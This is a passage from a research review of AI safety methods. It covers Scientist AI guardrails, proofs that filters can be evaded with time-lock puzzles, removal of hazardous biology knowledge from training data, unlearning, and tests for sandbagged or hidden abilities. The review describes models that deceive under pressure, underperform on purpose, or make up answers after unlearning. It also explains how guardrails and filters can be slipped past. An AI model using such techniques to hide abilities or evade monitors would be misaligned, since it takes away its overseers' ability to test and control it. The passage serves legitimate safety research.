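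They also do not expect a partly trained network to obey the rule, since its errors will be lopsided. They require only that the training process treat mirror-image predictors alike. Even this is hard to confirm from a system's behavior, and they do not say exactly how the formal rule relates to the informal one.

### Withholding risky answers

Ordinary code, called the *scaffold*, controls how the Predictor's answers are used. It may take consequences into account, but only through explicit rules that people can audit. For example, when several forecasts would each come true if published, it can select the one with the least predicted harm.

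Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm, both with the answer released and with it withheld. It withholds the answer if release would raise the *log-odds* of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set limit. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 without the answer and 3 in 10,000 with it. The log-odds rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would block the answer. If the safety rules are ambiguous, the estimate should account for each plausible reading.

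This approach works best when giving no answer is safe. A doctor who gets no answer in an emergency may do worse than one who gets a slightly risky answer, and the 2026 paper says that such cases need separate analysis. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 500 answers raises the odds of harm by 1% and the effects multiply, the odds end up about 145 times as high. The paper therefore has to assume separately that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would keep the total risk acceptable.

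### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a chosen harmful event, such as the system copying itself to a server outside its developers' control. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the posterior, and define two quantities:

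- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
- C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band.

The theorem bounds the probability of having a dangerous predictor by C × R at every step of training. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare and that training does not select for them.

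They argue that predictors that make enough errors to cause serious harm are rare, using the example of a guardrail that monitors a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

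The theorem does not assume independence, but the case for rarity is much weaker without it. A single learned habit, such as underestimating harms that build up slowly, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors had that habit, R would be at least 1% in some band. The 2026 paper accepts that such a systematic error would be dangerous but argues that it must also be rare. However, neural networks learn general habits, and the paper's appendix concedes that this rarity can disappear if the training objective barely penalizes the harmful errors.

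The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. Training does not reward a predictor for bringing about harm, so it could favor dangerous predictors only if they happened to share some feature with accurate ones. This is a good reason to expect less danger from a predictor than from a system rewarded for results, but it does not give a numerical estimate of C.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly, but researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Random starting networks also reveal little about the accurate predictors developers would want to use, because they are almost never accurate.

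A simpler result does not need the second assumption. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind a guardrail, the trained system will eventually be safe too. But this does not guarantee the safety of a system trained with a realistic amount of computing power.

The 2026 paper says that its safety argument does not cover

- people who deliberately use an honest Predictor to do harm,
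- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power,
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to steer the result,
- hostile questions written to trick the system,
- agents built on top of the Predictor, or several Predictors interacting.

It also does not establish that the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards. The theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it does not count a real hazard as danger if that estimate leaves it out.

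Malign priors are a problem here too. The 2025 proposal argues that a theory with a hidden agenda takes longer to describe and so gets less weight. This reply is incomplete, because Xu's schemers evolve inside a simple universe and add nothing to its description. The proposal's better answer is that a network with limited computing power can't work out elaborate schemes while predicting everything else well. The 2026 paper adds that if the posterior gives a hidden schemer significant weight, the system will predict harm and withhold more answers. That helps only if the hypothesis about the schemer predicts the harm, and the hypothesis that best serves a schemer would not predict it.

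LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement of the paper, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports a much narrower claim about goals that arise inside the Predictor. A more accurate Predictor could also be more useful to someone designing a weapon.

### When a predictor becomes part of an agent

A system that predicts agents well has to represent their goals and plans, and one worry is that it will start to act on them. The reply is that a historian can explain a tyrant's strategy without adopting it. The Predictor reports how likely a person is to lie, whereas a language model asked to play that person may actually lie. If part of the network did pursue a goal, it would have to reveal its reasoning in the Explainer's statements or keep making coordinated errors, which the theorem is meant to cover. Bengio and colleagues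 acknowledge that a network might also hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so its explanations may be incomplete.

The separation between predicting and imitating is also easy to undo. The design is said to lose no information because it could reproduce a language model's next-word predictions. If so, anyone with free access to the Predictor could use those predictions to rebuild a system that writes as a person with goals would.

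A more direct way to turn the Predictor into an agent is to ask it repeatedly what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out each answer and include the results in the next question. The 2025 proposal describes this procedure and notes that it could bring back situational awareness. The user supplies the goal, the growing list of results serves as memory, and the Predictor provides the abilities.

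Bengio's planned agent would instead estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal. Its goals would be explicit, and according to the summary of Wiblin's interview, the same model would serve as agent and guardrail, so neither would have a reason to trick the other. But even without such a reason, a search for good actions can find plans the guardrail wrongly approves, just as repeated retries could get a harmful plan past Yudkowsky's separate questioner. The theorem does not cover scattered honest errors, but a search concentrates them by selecting the plans they let through. LawZero is still working to extend its safety argument to agents.

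Even a predictor that never acts can recommend building an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, points out that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to cure it. A guardrail could withhold that answer, or people could ask about the risks before following it. In the comments on Wiblin's interview, one reader hoped the system would tell people that their plan for aligning a more powerful AI had an 88.5% chance of ending in doom. Another replied that some people would never ask, and others would go ahead anyway because they feared someone more reckless would beat them.

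The forum post also argues that a system cannot learn what causes what unless it acts. Observations alone often fit several explanations, but a Predictor can learn from records of experiments that people performed. It could also suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between two theories and leave people to carry it out. Relying on people would be slower than letting an AI run the laboratory, but the Predictor could still learn about causes without acting.

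### Filters and the systems they check

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that filters outside a model cannot always make it safe. The main result uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a sealed message that is quick to create but takes a known amount of computation to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in such a puzzle and puts it in an ordinary-looking prompt. A powerful model has time to open the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't. The filter cannot block only the harmful prompts, because it cannot distinguish them from innocent ones.

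They also prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers. For any model, there can be another that runs about as fast and gives answers that are harmful by some standard, but that no efficient filter can tell from the original model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it assumes the filter cannot consult that standard of harm. Both results depend on widely used kinds of cryptographic assumptions.

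Ball and colleagues apply their argument directly to Scientist AI. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so their main result would not apply. But they ask why anyone would still use the untrusted AI if a trustworthy AI of equal capability were available. One possible answer is that the two do different jobs. An agent that already runs a laboratory may be worth monitoring even if the monitor could give equally good advice. Companies may also keep using untrusted agents whatever safety researchers recommend.

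The proofs show that some models defeat such filters, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. So the results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that guardrails usually fail. The main result requires innocent prompts to vary a lot, which gives the attacker somewhere to hide the puzzle. A molecule designer that accepts only an enzyme from a short list and a toxicity limit leaves very little room to hide it. Narrowing the task can therefore make a guardrail more reliable, even if the guardrail requires a lot of knowledge.

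### Whether it can arrive in time

Neither the 2025 proposal nor the 2026 paper reports an experiment on a working Scientist AI. The proposal notes that researchers had tried the necessary Bayesian methods only on theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems. LawZero's study of disturbed internal activity tested ordinary language models, so it doesn't provide evidence that the Predictor works.

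Bengio described two lines of experiments to Wiblin. In the first, LawZero would train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune existing models to behave more like Scientist AI. Fine-tuning would show sooner whether honesty improves without reducing ability, but it would lose the mathematical guarantees, because the model would already have learned to imitate people.

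LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, whereas a full-scale model would cost billions. Bengio expected a stronger demonstration to take another year or two. The design can reuse current network architectures and much of the same training text, so companies could adopt it without starting over. Bengio also thought it might be more capable than current models because it would learn causes. Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would already have a reason to invest in the design. Bengio replied that companies were preoccupied with small improvements and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

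He accepts that the work may come too late but thinks it would be irrational not to try. That is a good reason to fund the research, but not to rely on it. A guardrail seems the most realistic early use, because it could monitor existing agents before anyone trains a full-scale Scientist AI.

### What would decide between goals and abilities

The most useful evidence would come from training many predictors to similar accuracy and searching for those that consistently underestimate the same harm. If such predictors became more common as training continued, C would be large and the case for removing goals would weaken. If they stayed rare as the models grew, keeping broad abilities would look much safer. The case for removing abilities depends instead on whether a capable system can rebuild those its developers left out.

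The choice also depends on who can use the system. Giving a capable predictor a goal may take only a short program that repeatedly queries it for the next action, while giving a narrow molecule designer a good model of people would take data and training. Leaving out abilities is therefore safer when outsiders can query the system freely or copy it. Removing goals makes more sense when a trusted operator controls the questions and the work requires broad understanding. A guardrail for general-purpose agents has to recognize deception and predict distant harm, so its developers cannot leave those abilities out. A molecule designer doesn't need those abilities, so its developers could remove them along with its goals.

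## How an ability is kept out of a trained model

Developers can keep a subject such as virology out of a language model fairly well, and their methods have improved quickly since 2025. There is much less evidence that they can keep out a general skill such as planning or understanding other people. They can remove relevant text before training, control which parts of the network learn from such text, or change the model after training.

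Most of this research aims to stop people from misusing *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Users can fine-tune such a model on whatever its developers left out, so researchers usually measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

### Removing documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without documents about hazardous biology. Their filter has two stages:

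1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and rejects those that score as hazardous. A document that only mentions a pathogen in passing can still get through.

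The classifier processes so few documents that it adds only about 0.83% to the training computation. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which together made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

The researchers tested the models on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, over about 10,000 steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the parameters). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not give the filtered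 models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a later safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on forbidden topics.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 305 million tokens is not much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power. The datasets and tests they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to make.

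The filter did not stop the models from using facts supplied to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, because they could still read a passage and reason from it. Similarly, a molecule designer with a web search tool could look up what its developers had filtered out. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses worked against both fine-tuning and a prompt that supplied the relevant facts.

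Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. But even the model trained on unfiltered data knew little about these weapons, so the experiment could not show how well the filter would work on a stronger model.

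One study of filtering training data showed that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified harmful documents most accurately in a preliminary test, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used a small classifier to flag documents and Claude to check them. The filter was meant to weaken the model's knowledge of weapons, but the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that the preliminary test was unrepresentative because its documents were written by language models.

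### Removing words instead of documents

A long article about food might contain only 30 words about salmonella, but a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. A model can learn even from short fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighboring subject. To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which respond to medical topics. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then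 trained a classifier that needed less compute to label the rest of the text.

In one version of the method, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never reads them. Both versions preserved more of the model's ability in biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured their *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. Both gaps widened as the models grew. One filtered model generated the claim that "bone cysts are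 a type of bacteria", and the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

The trend with model size is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from a few examples in its prompt.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a filtered model needs before it predicts such papers as well as an unfiltered one. At about a billion parameters, it needed 0.10 million tokens after document filtering and 0.23 million after token filtering, so the 7,000-fold slowdown also does not mean that restoring the knowledge takes 7,000 times as much training. Both figures are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers used different tests. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style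 of medical papers long before it can answer questions about them.

Glarou and Jaggi made medical ability harder to recover by adding active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. Recovery then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone, but still only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model. For a model a ninth of the size, suppression only tripled the number of tokens needed. The larger model also lost slightly more of its biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

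A model that knows nothing about a subject may still need to recognize it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other questions notably more often. Rathi and Radford think the model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. An AI that designs molecules could perhaps learn to decline questions outside chemistry in the same way, without understanding them.

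### Routing a subject into removable parts

Filters depend on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flags are harmless. They try to reduce the effect of labeling errors by controlling where in the network a model stores knowledge of a subject.

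They reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Training then treats each document in one of three ways:

- If the document is clearly about the unwanted subject, training adjusts only the reserved part.
- If it is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off while the rest of the network learns.
- If its label is uncertain, the whole network learns from it as usual.

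After training, the developers set the reserved parameters to zero.

This approach can work even when some documents aren't labeled correctly. Once the reserved part is good at the unwanted subject, training on an unlabeled document about that subject mostly adjusts that part. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

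The researchers also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data. Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as for a model trained with a strict filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. After a standard unlearning method, restoring it took only 50 steps. The model needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

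In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of several subjects its own removable module. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the Lisp programming language. When the model trained on virology, the virology module always learned, while the rest of the network learned only about half the time. Switching off a module gave results close to those of a separate model trained without that subject. This held in tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

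One training run can therefore replace several. Producing a general version and one for each of the four subjects this way cost a fifth as much as training five models on filtered data. A company could give a vaccine laboratory the virology module and leave it out of a molecule designer for other customers. But the company would still have a complete model, which someone could steal.

### Unlearning after training

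Unlearning starts with a trained model and two sets of examples, one of material to forget and one of material to keep. Some methods train the model to predict the first set badly and the second set well. Others train it to assign equal probability to every possible next token when processing the material to forget. A third approach, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity on that material toward a random pattern while keeping its activity on other text stable.

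These methods need little compute and few labels, but they often hide knowledge without removing it. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, fine-tuning needed a thirteenth as much text to undo RMU as to undo token removal.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can retain knowledge of an ability even after training has removed almost all sign of it from the model's behavior. They trained one small model on English and Korean and a mostly identical model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its parameters still held something useful about Korean that did not show in its outputs.

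A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

### Distilling the unlearned model

This result suggests a way to make unlearning last. Developers first unlearn the unwanted material, then distill the resulting model into a fresh network by training it on that model's outputs. The fresh network picks up the old one's remaining abilities without inheriting knowledge that the old one no longer shows. Lee and colleagues found that this greatly slowed relearning, in some cases almost to the speed of a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

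Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. They replaced its parameters with

(1 − α) × unlearned parameters + α × β × random noise

α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if both are 1, the network starts from scratch. The damaged network then learns to copy the undamaged one. More damage makes the unlearning last longer but requires more repair. At its strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

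The method worked less well on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. It made knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks harder to restore, but lowered general-knowledge scores by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. A company with more computing power might do better.

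### Why a subject is easier to remove than a skill

Filtering worked for hazardous biology, but earlier attempts to filter out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge from a small share of documents better than it suits propensities, because a model doesn't need precise facts to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. It may even need to have seen bad behavior to avoid it.

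Filtering training data is a poor way to keep a model from learning to plan or to understand people, because no small set of documents teaches these abilities. Glarou and Jaggi limit their method to capabilities that a model can acquire only from data in a particular domain. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text containing medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model better at medicine.

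Of the four abilities, an open-ended world model is the easiest to target, because developers can remove it one subject at a time. They can also filter out some of what a model would need to know about its situation. Tice and colleagues did this crudely in an experiment that filtered AI discourse. They suggest a narrower filter for details of how developers test and monitor models, as do Rathi and Radford.

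*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) proposes replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders, both in the training text and in users' questions, and restoring the names in the answers. The resulting model is meant to be able to work with a text it is given but remember few facts about the things named in it. Replacing the names of AI companies and their products in the same way could keep a system from knowing who built it and who tests it, though tests and fine-tuning would still give it clues.

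To keep an AI from learning to model other minds, developers could filter psychology textbooks and negotiation manuals out of its training data. But a detective story also requires the reader to track what each character knows, and a laboratory manual warns against mistakes its author expected readers to make. Planning is just as widespread, since recipes, proofs and computer programs all arrange steps toward a result. A filter strict enough to remove every example of these abilities would leave very little text. Developers could instead train only on molecular structures and measurements, but the result would not be a language model.

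Experiments on grammar suggest what happens when a filter removes only the most direct examples. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes a method of deleting every sentence that contains a certain construction, training a model on the rest, and testing whether the model learned the rule anyway. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examines which of the remaining sentences teach such rules. Some contain direct examples that the filter missed. It missed "those products", for instance, because "products" was not on its list of nouns. Others contain related constructions that follow a similar rule.

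In *Under the Influence* (2026), removing examples of one linguistic pattern had a large effect only on models trained on small amounts of text. This fits the idea that a general skill will come back as training continues. But in the same study, removing the text that supported particular facts had an even smaller effect, lowering accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. The models knew few of the facts to begin with, with one scoring 13.4%, so there was little for the filter to remove. Still, the result is a reason not to distinguish too sharply between subjects and skills, since a fact that can be inferred from many sources may be as hard to filter out as a rule of grammar.

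### Attempts to remove a skill

Lee and colleagues came closest to removing a skill in a second experiment, where they tried to make a small model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. With the best unlearning method, the model got 80% of the addition and subtraction problems right and only 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. Distillation then made the loss much harder to reverse. The methods can therefore work on more than facts. But multiplication problems are easy to identify, and a model can fail at them without failing at much else.

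Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove either mathematics or Python programming from existing models. They found neurons that responded both to programming keywords and to numbers, so deleting the neurons for one skill would damage the other. Their more successful method leaves the skill in place. When it detects internal activity typical of, say, mathematics problems, it stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." In most tests, this cut performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. But anyone who controls the software can switch the detector off. Planning would also be hard to block this way, because a model may plan while doing almost anything.

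*Reveal and Release* (2025) reports a more complete result for programming. The researchers had a model write solutions to short Python problems, then used those solutions as examples of what to forget and school mathematics as examples of what to keep. The model's success rate on one set of Python problems fell to zero, but it could still do the mathematics. If researchers tried to remove planning in a similar way, the mathematics examples would teach the skill they were trying to remove, because solving a mathematics problem in several steps is itself a kind of planning.

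Contrasting situations may work better than contrasting texts. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) collected questions that a model answered truthfully in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure, for example when it was instructed to agree with the user. They first trained the model to give its neutral answer in both settings. This removed almost all the deception, but the model also began to ignore instructions in general, including harmless ones and requests to keep a secret.

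Tang and Khanna then trained the model to mention the pressure in its reasoning and resist it. In two 32-billion-parameter models, deception fell from 50–67% of test cases to 1–2.5%, and the models still followed other instructions. The training changed the models' propensity to deceive and not their ability, since they still had the correct information and could presumably still give false answers. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive answers brought most of the deception back. Tang and Khanna made a version of the simpler method withstand those ten steps by simulating the attack during training, but the model then made worse use of its instructions.

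## Testing whether an omitted ability is really absent

A system that passes a fair test has the ability, but one that fails might pass a different test. Suppose developers remove a molecule designer's ability to predict how chemists will react to its reports, then test it with 50 questions, all of which it gets wrong. This shows only that it failed those 50 questions. The ability might still appear with different wording, a few worked examples, or a little more training. A model may also underperform on purpose, which makes its scores a poor guide to what it can do.

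In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask for a professional translation but can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. It is also hard to say when a prompt supplies some of the abilities a task-limited AI might lack, such as recognizing tests or planning. Asking a model whether a conversation is a test tells it that tests exist, and telling it to list every step before acting gives it part of a plan.

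When a system fails a test, its ability could be in any of three conditions:

- *Present but unused.* Something that adds no relevant information, such as a new wording, brings the ability out.
- *Easily relearned.* No prompt brings it out, but the system regains it with much less training than a system that never had it.
- *Absent.* The system needs about as much training to acquire it as a system that never had it.

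To tell whether an ability is absent or just easy to relearn, testers need a comparison model that never had it. Lee and colleagues used a model trained only on English for this purpose in their Korean experiment. For a large commercial model, creating a comparison model would mean paying for a second training run.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works if they know the model has the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built *password-locked models*. They fine-tuned each model to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

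Fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer carries less information. Examples from one part of a locked subject often unlocked other parts, even when those parts had different passwords. Examples from a subject that the lock didn't cover helped much less.

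Recovery was less reliable without good examples. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked model did better than that model but often fell well short of its hidden performance. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked less well on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating such a poor mathematician that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

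That weakness matters for long-horizon planning, where testers would lack both of the things that made elicitation work in these experiments. Nobody can write example plans better than the best human plans, and it might take years to find out whether a ten-year plan was good.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more methods on models with hidden abilities. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could recover those abilities by prompting and fine-tuning, but not by directly altering a model's internal activity. It then describes a different way of altering that activity, which did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. A claim that an ability is absent should therefore not depend on one technique having failed. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers is still the most widely adopted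 approach, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

Password-locked models may be too easy to unlock, however, to test elicitation methods well. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that when anyone could unlock a model, a method's success on it shows only that the lock was weak. The paper describes test models designed to resist both prompting and further training. But a very strong lock may destroy the ability it was meant to hide, and researchers would then blame an elicitation method for failing to recover something that no longer existed.

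The more often a method brings out hidden abilities, the stronger the evidence of absence when it finds nothing. Suppose testers think an ability is equally likely to be present or absent, and their method brings out 90% of hidden abilities. If it finds nothing, the chance that the ability is present falls from 50% to 9% (0.05/0.55). If the method brings out only 60%, the chance falls to 29% (0.20/0.70). Testers also have to estimate this success rate from a small number of models. A method that brought out the hidden ability in all eleven test models could still fail on as many as 24% of similar models, at 95% confidence, and its success rate may be different for an ability that nobody hid on purpose.

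Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied knowledge that they had not hidden themselves, using Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political topics. Qwen3 models, for example, often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally gave correct ones, so they evidently had the knowledge. On 90 such questions, several techniques made the answers more truthful, though none eliminated false answers. The best techniques also worked on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Testers who had not seen the occasional correct answer could easily have mistaken some of this censored knowledge for ignorance.

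### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If a model answers correctly after fine-tuning on a subject, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. To distinguish between these, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took a set of facts that a model was supposed to have unlearned, retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one historical event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, it must have kept them.

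Their standard for removal is strict. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The fact is gone only if nobody could tell from the model's parameters which answer had been in its training data. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the model's parameters before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the correct answer. I is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

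Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, mostly on Llama 3 8B. When the facts had been learned in pretraining, retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that the model lost much of its other knowledge, retraining recovered a lot of the forgotten material.

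The 88% is a ratio of test scores, so it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, which is 36% of the original's score. At a ratio of 88%, the unlearned model would have kept most of the knowledge, with about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The methods looked better on facts the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, which were the birth years of invented people. After two of the three methods, the ratio was below 35%, not far from the result of guessing. Developers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes older ones.

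The Deeb–Roger test can show that knowledge remains, but it can't prove that it is gone. A model might hide each fact differently, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also requires facts that reveal nothing about one another. Developers could probably find such facts about how they monitor a model, because knowing one detail of the monitoring need not reveal another. They could not do this for planning or for understanding people, where practice on some problems improves performance on the rest. Deeb and Roger give programming as an example of an ability their test cannot cover.

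### Looking for an answer inside the model

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) looks for knowledge without retraining the model. The method is based on a police test in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly and records its internal activity at each option. The average difference in activity between the correct option and the wrong ones gives a pattern that marks an option as recognized as correct. On a new question, the option that best matches this pattern is the one the model seems to recognize, even if it gives a different answer.

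In eight models told to contradict what they knew, the method picked the correct option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it did so 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It also worked on a password-locked model (93%) and on one trained with circuit breaking (90%). After RMU, the rate for one model fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions whose answers it had never known.

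Dingeto treats a drop like this as evidence that the knowledge is gone, but does not claim that it is impossible to relearn. In the Deeb–Roger test, facts returned after RMU, so the two tests seem to measure different things. RMU disrupts the internal activity that Dingeto's method reads, so a model could fail to show recognition while its parameters still hold enough to restore the facts. A positive result therefore reveals knowledge that the model's answers don't, but a negative result doesn't show whether the knowledge is absent or easily relearned.

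The method also needs a list of possible answers, so it cannot test open-ended planning. It cannot distinguish knowledge that a model lost from knowledge it never had, and it failed on a model that Dingeto trained specifically to defeat it.

### Whether a model admits what it has lost

Asking a model what it doesn't know is easier than examining its internals, but the answers are unreliable. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that none left a model both useful and honest about its gaps. After unlearning with RMU, a model declined to answer or expressed uncertainty on only 1.36% of the questions it was supposed to have forgotten. It usually made something up instead. For example, when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, it invented a description.

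Training a model to say "I don't know" can make knowledge seem absent when it is still there. One model trained this way often declined to answer in conversation but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so it had learned to decline without losing the knowledge. When Gu and colleagues added this training after RMU, the model declined 63% of questions at first, but still declined only 26% of all questions after a mild follow-up.

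Even when an unlearned model chooses "I don't know" from a list, it may be choosing by the option's position. Some unlearned models chose "I don't know" very often when it was the fifth option. When the researchers replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the models chose that about as often. When the position of the extra option varied at random, the models chose either sentence about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

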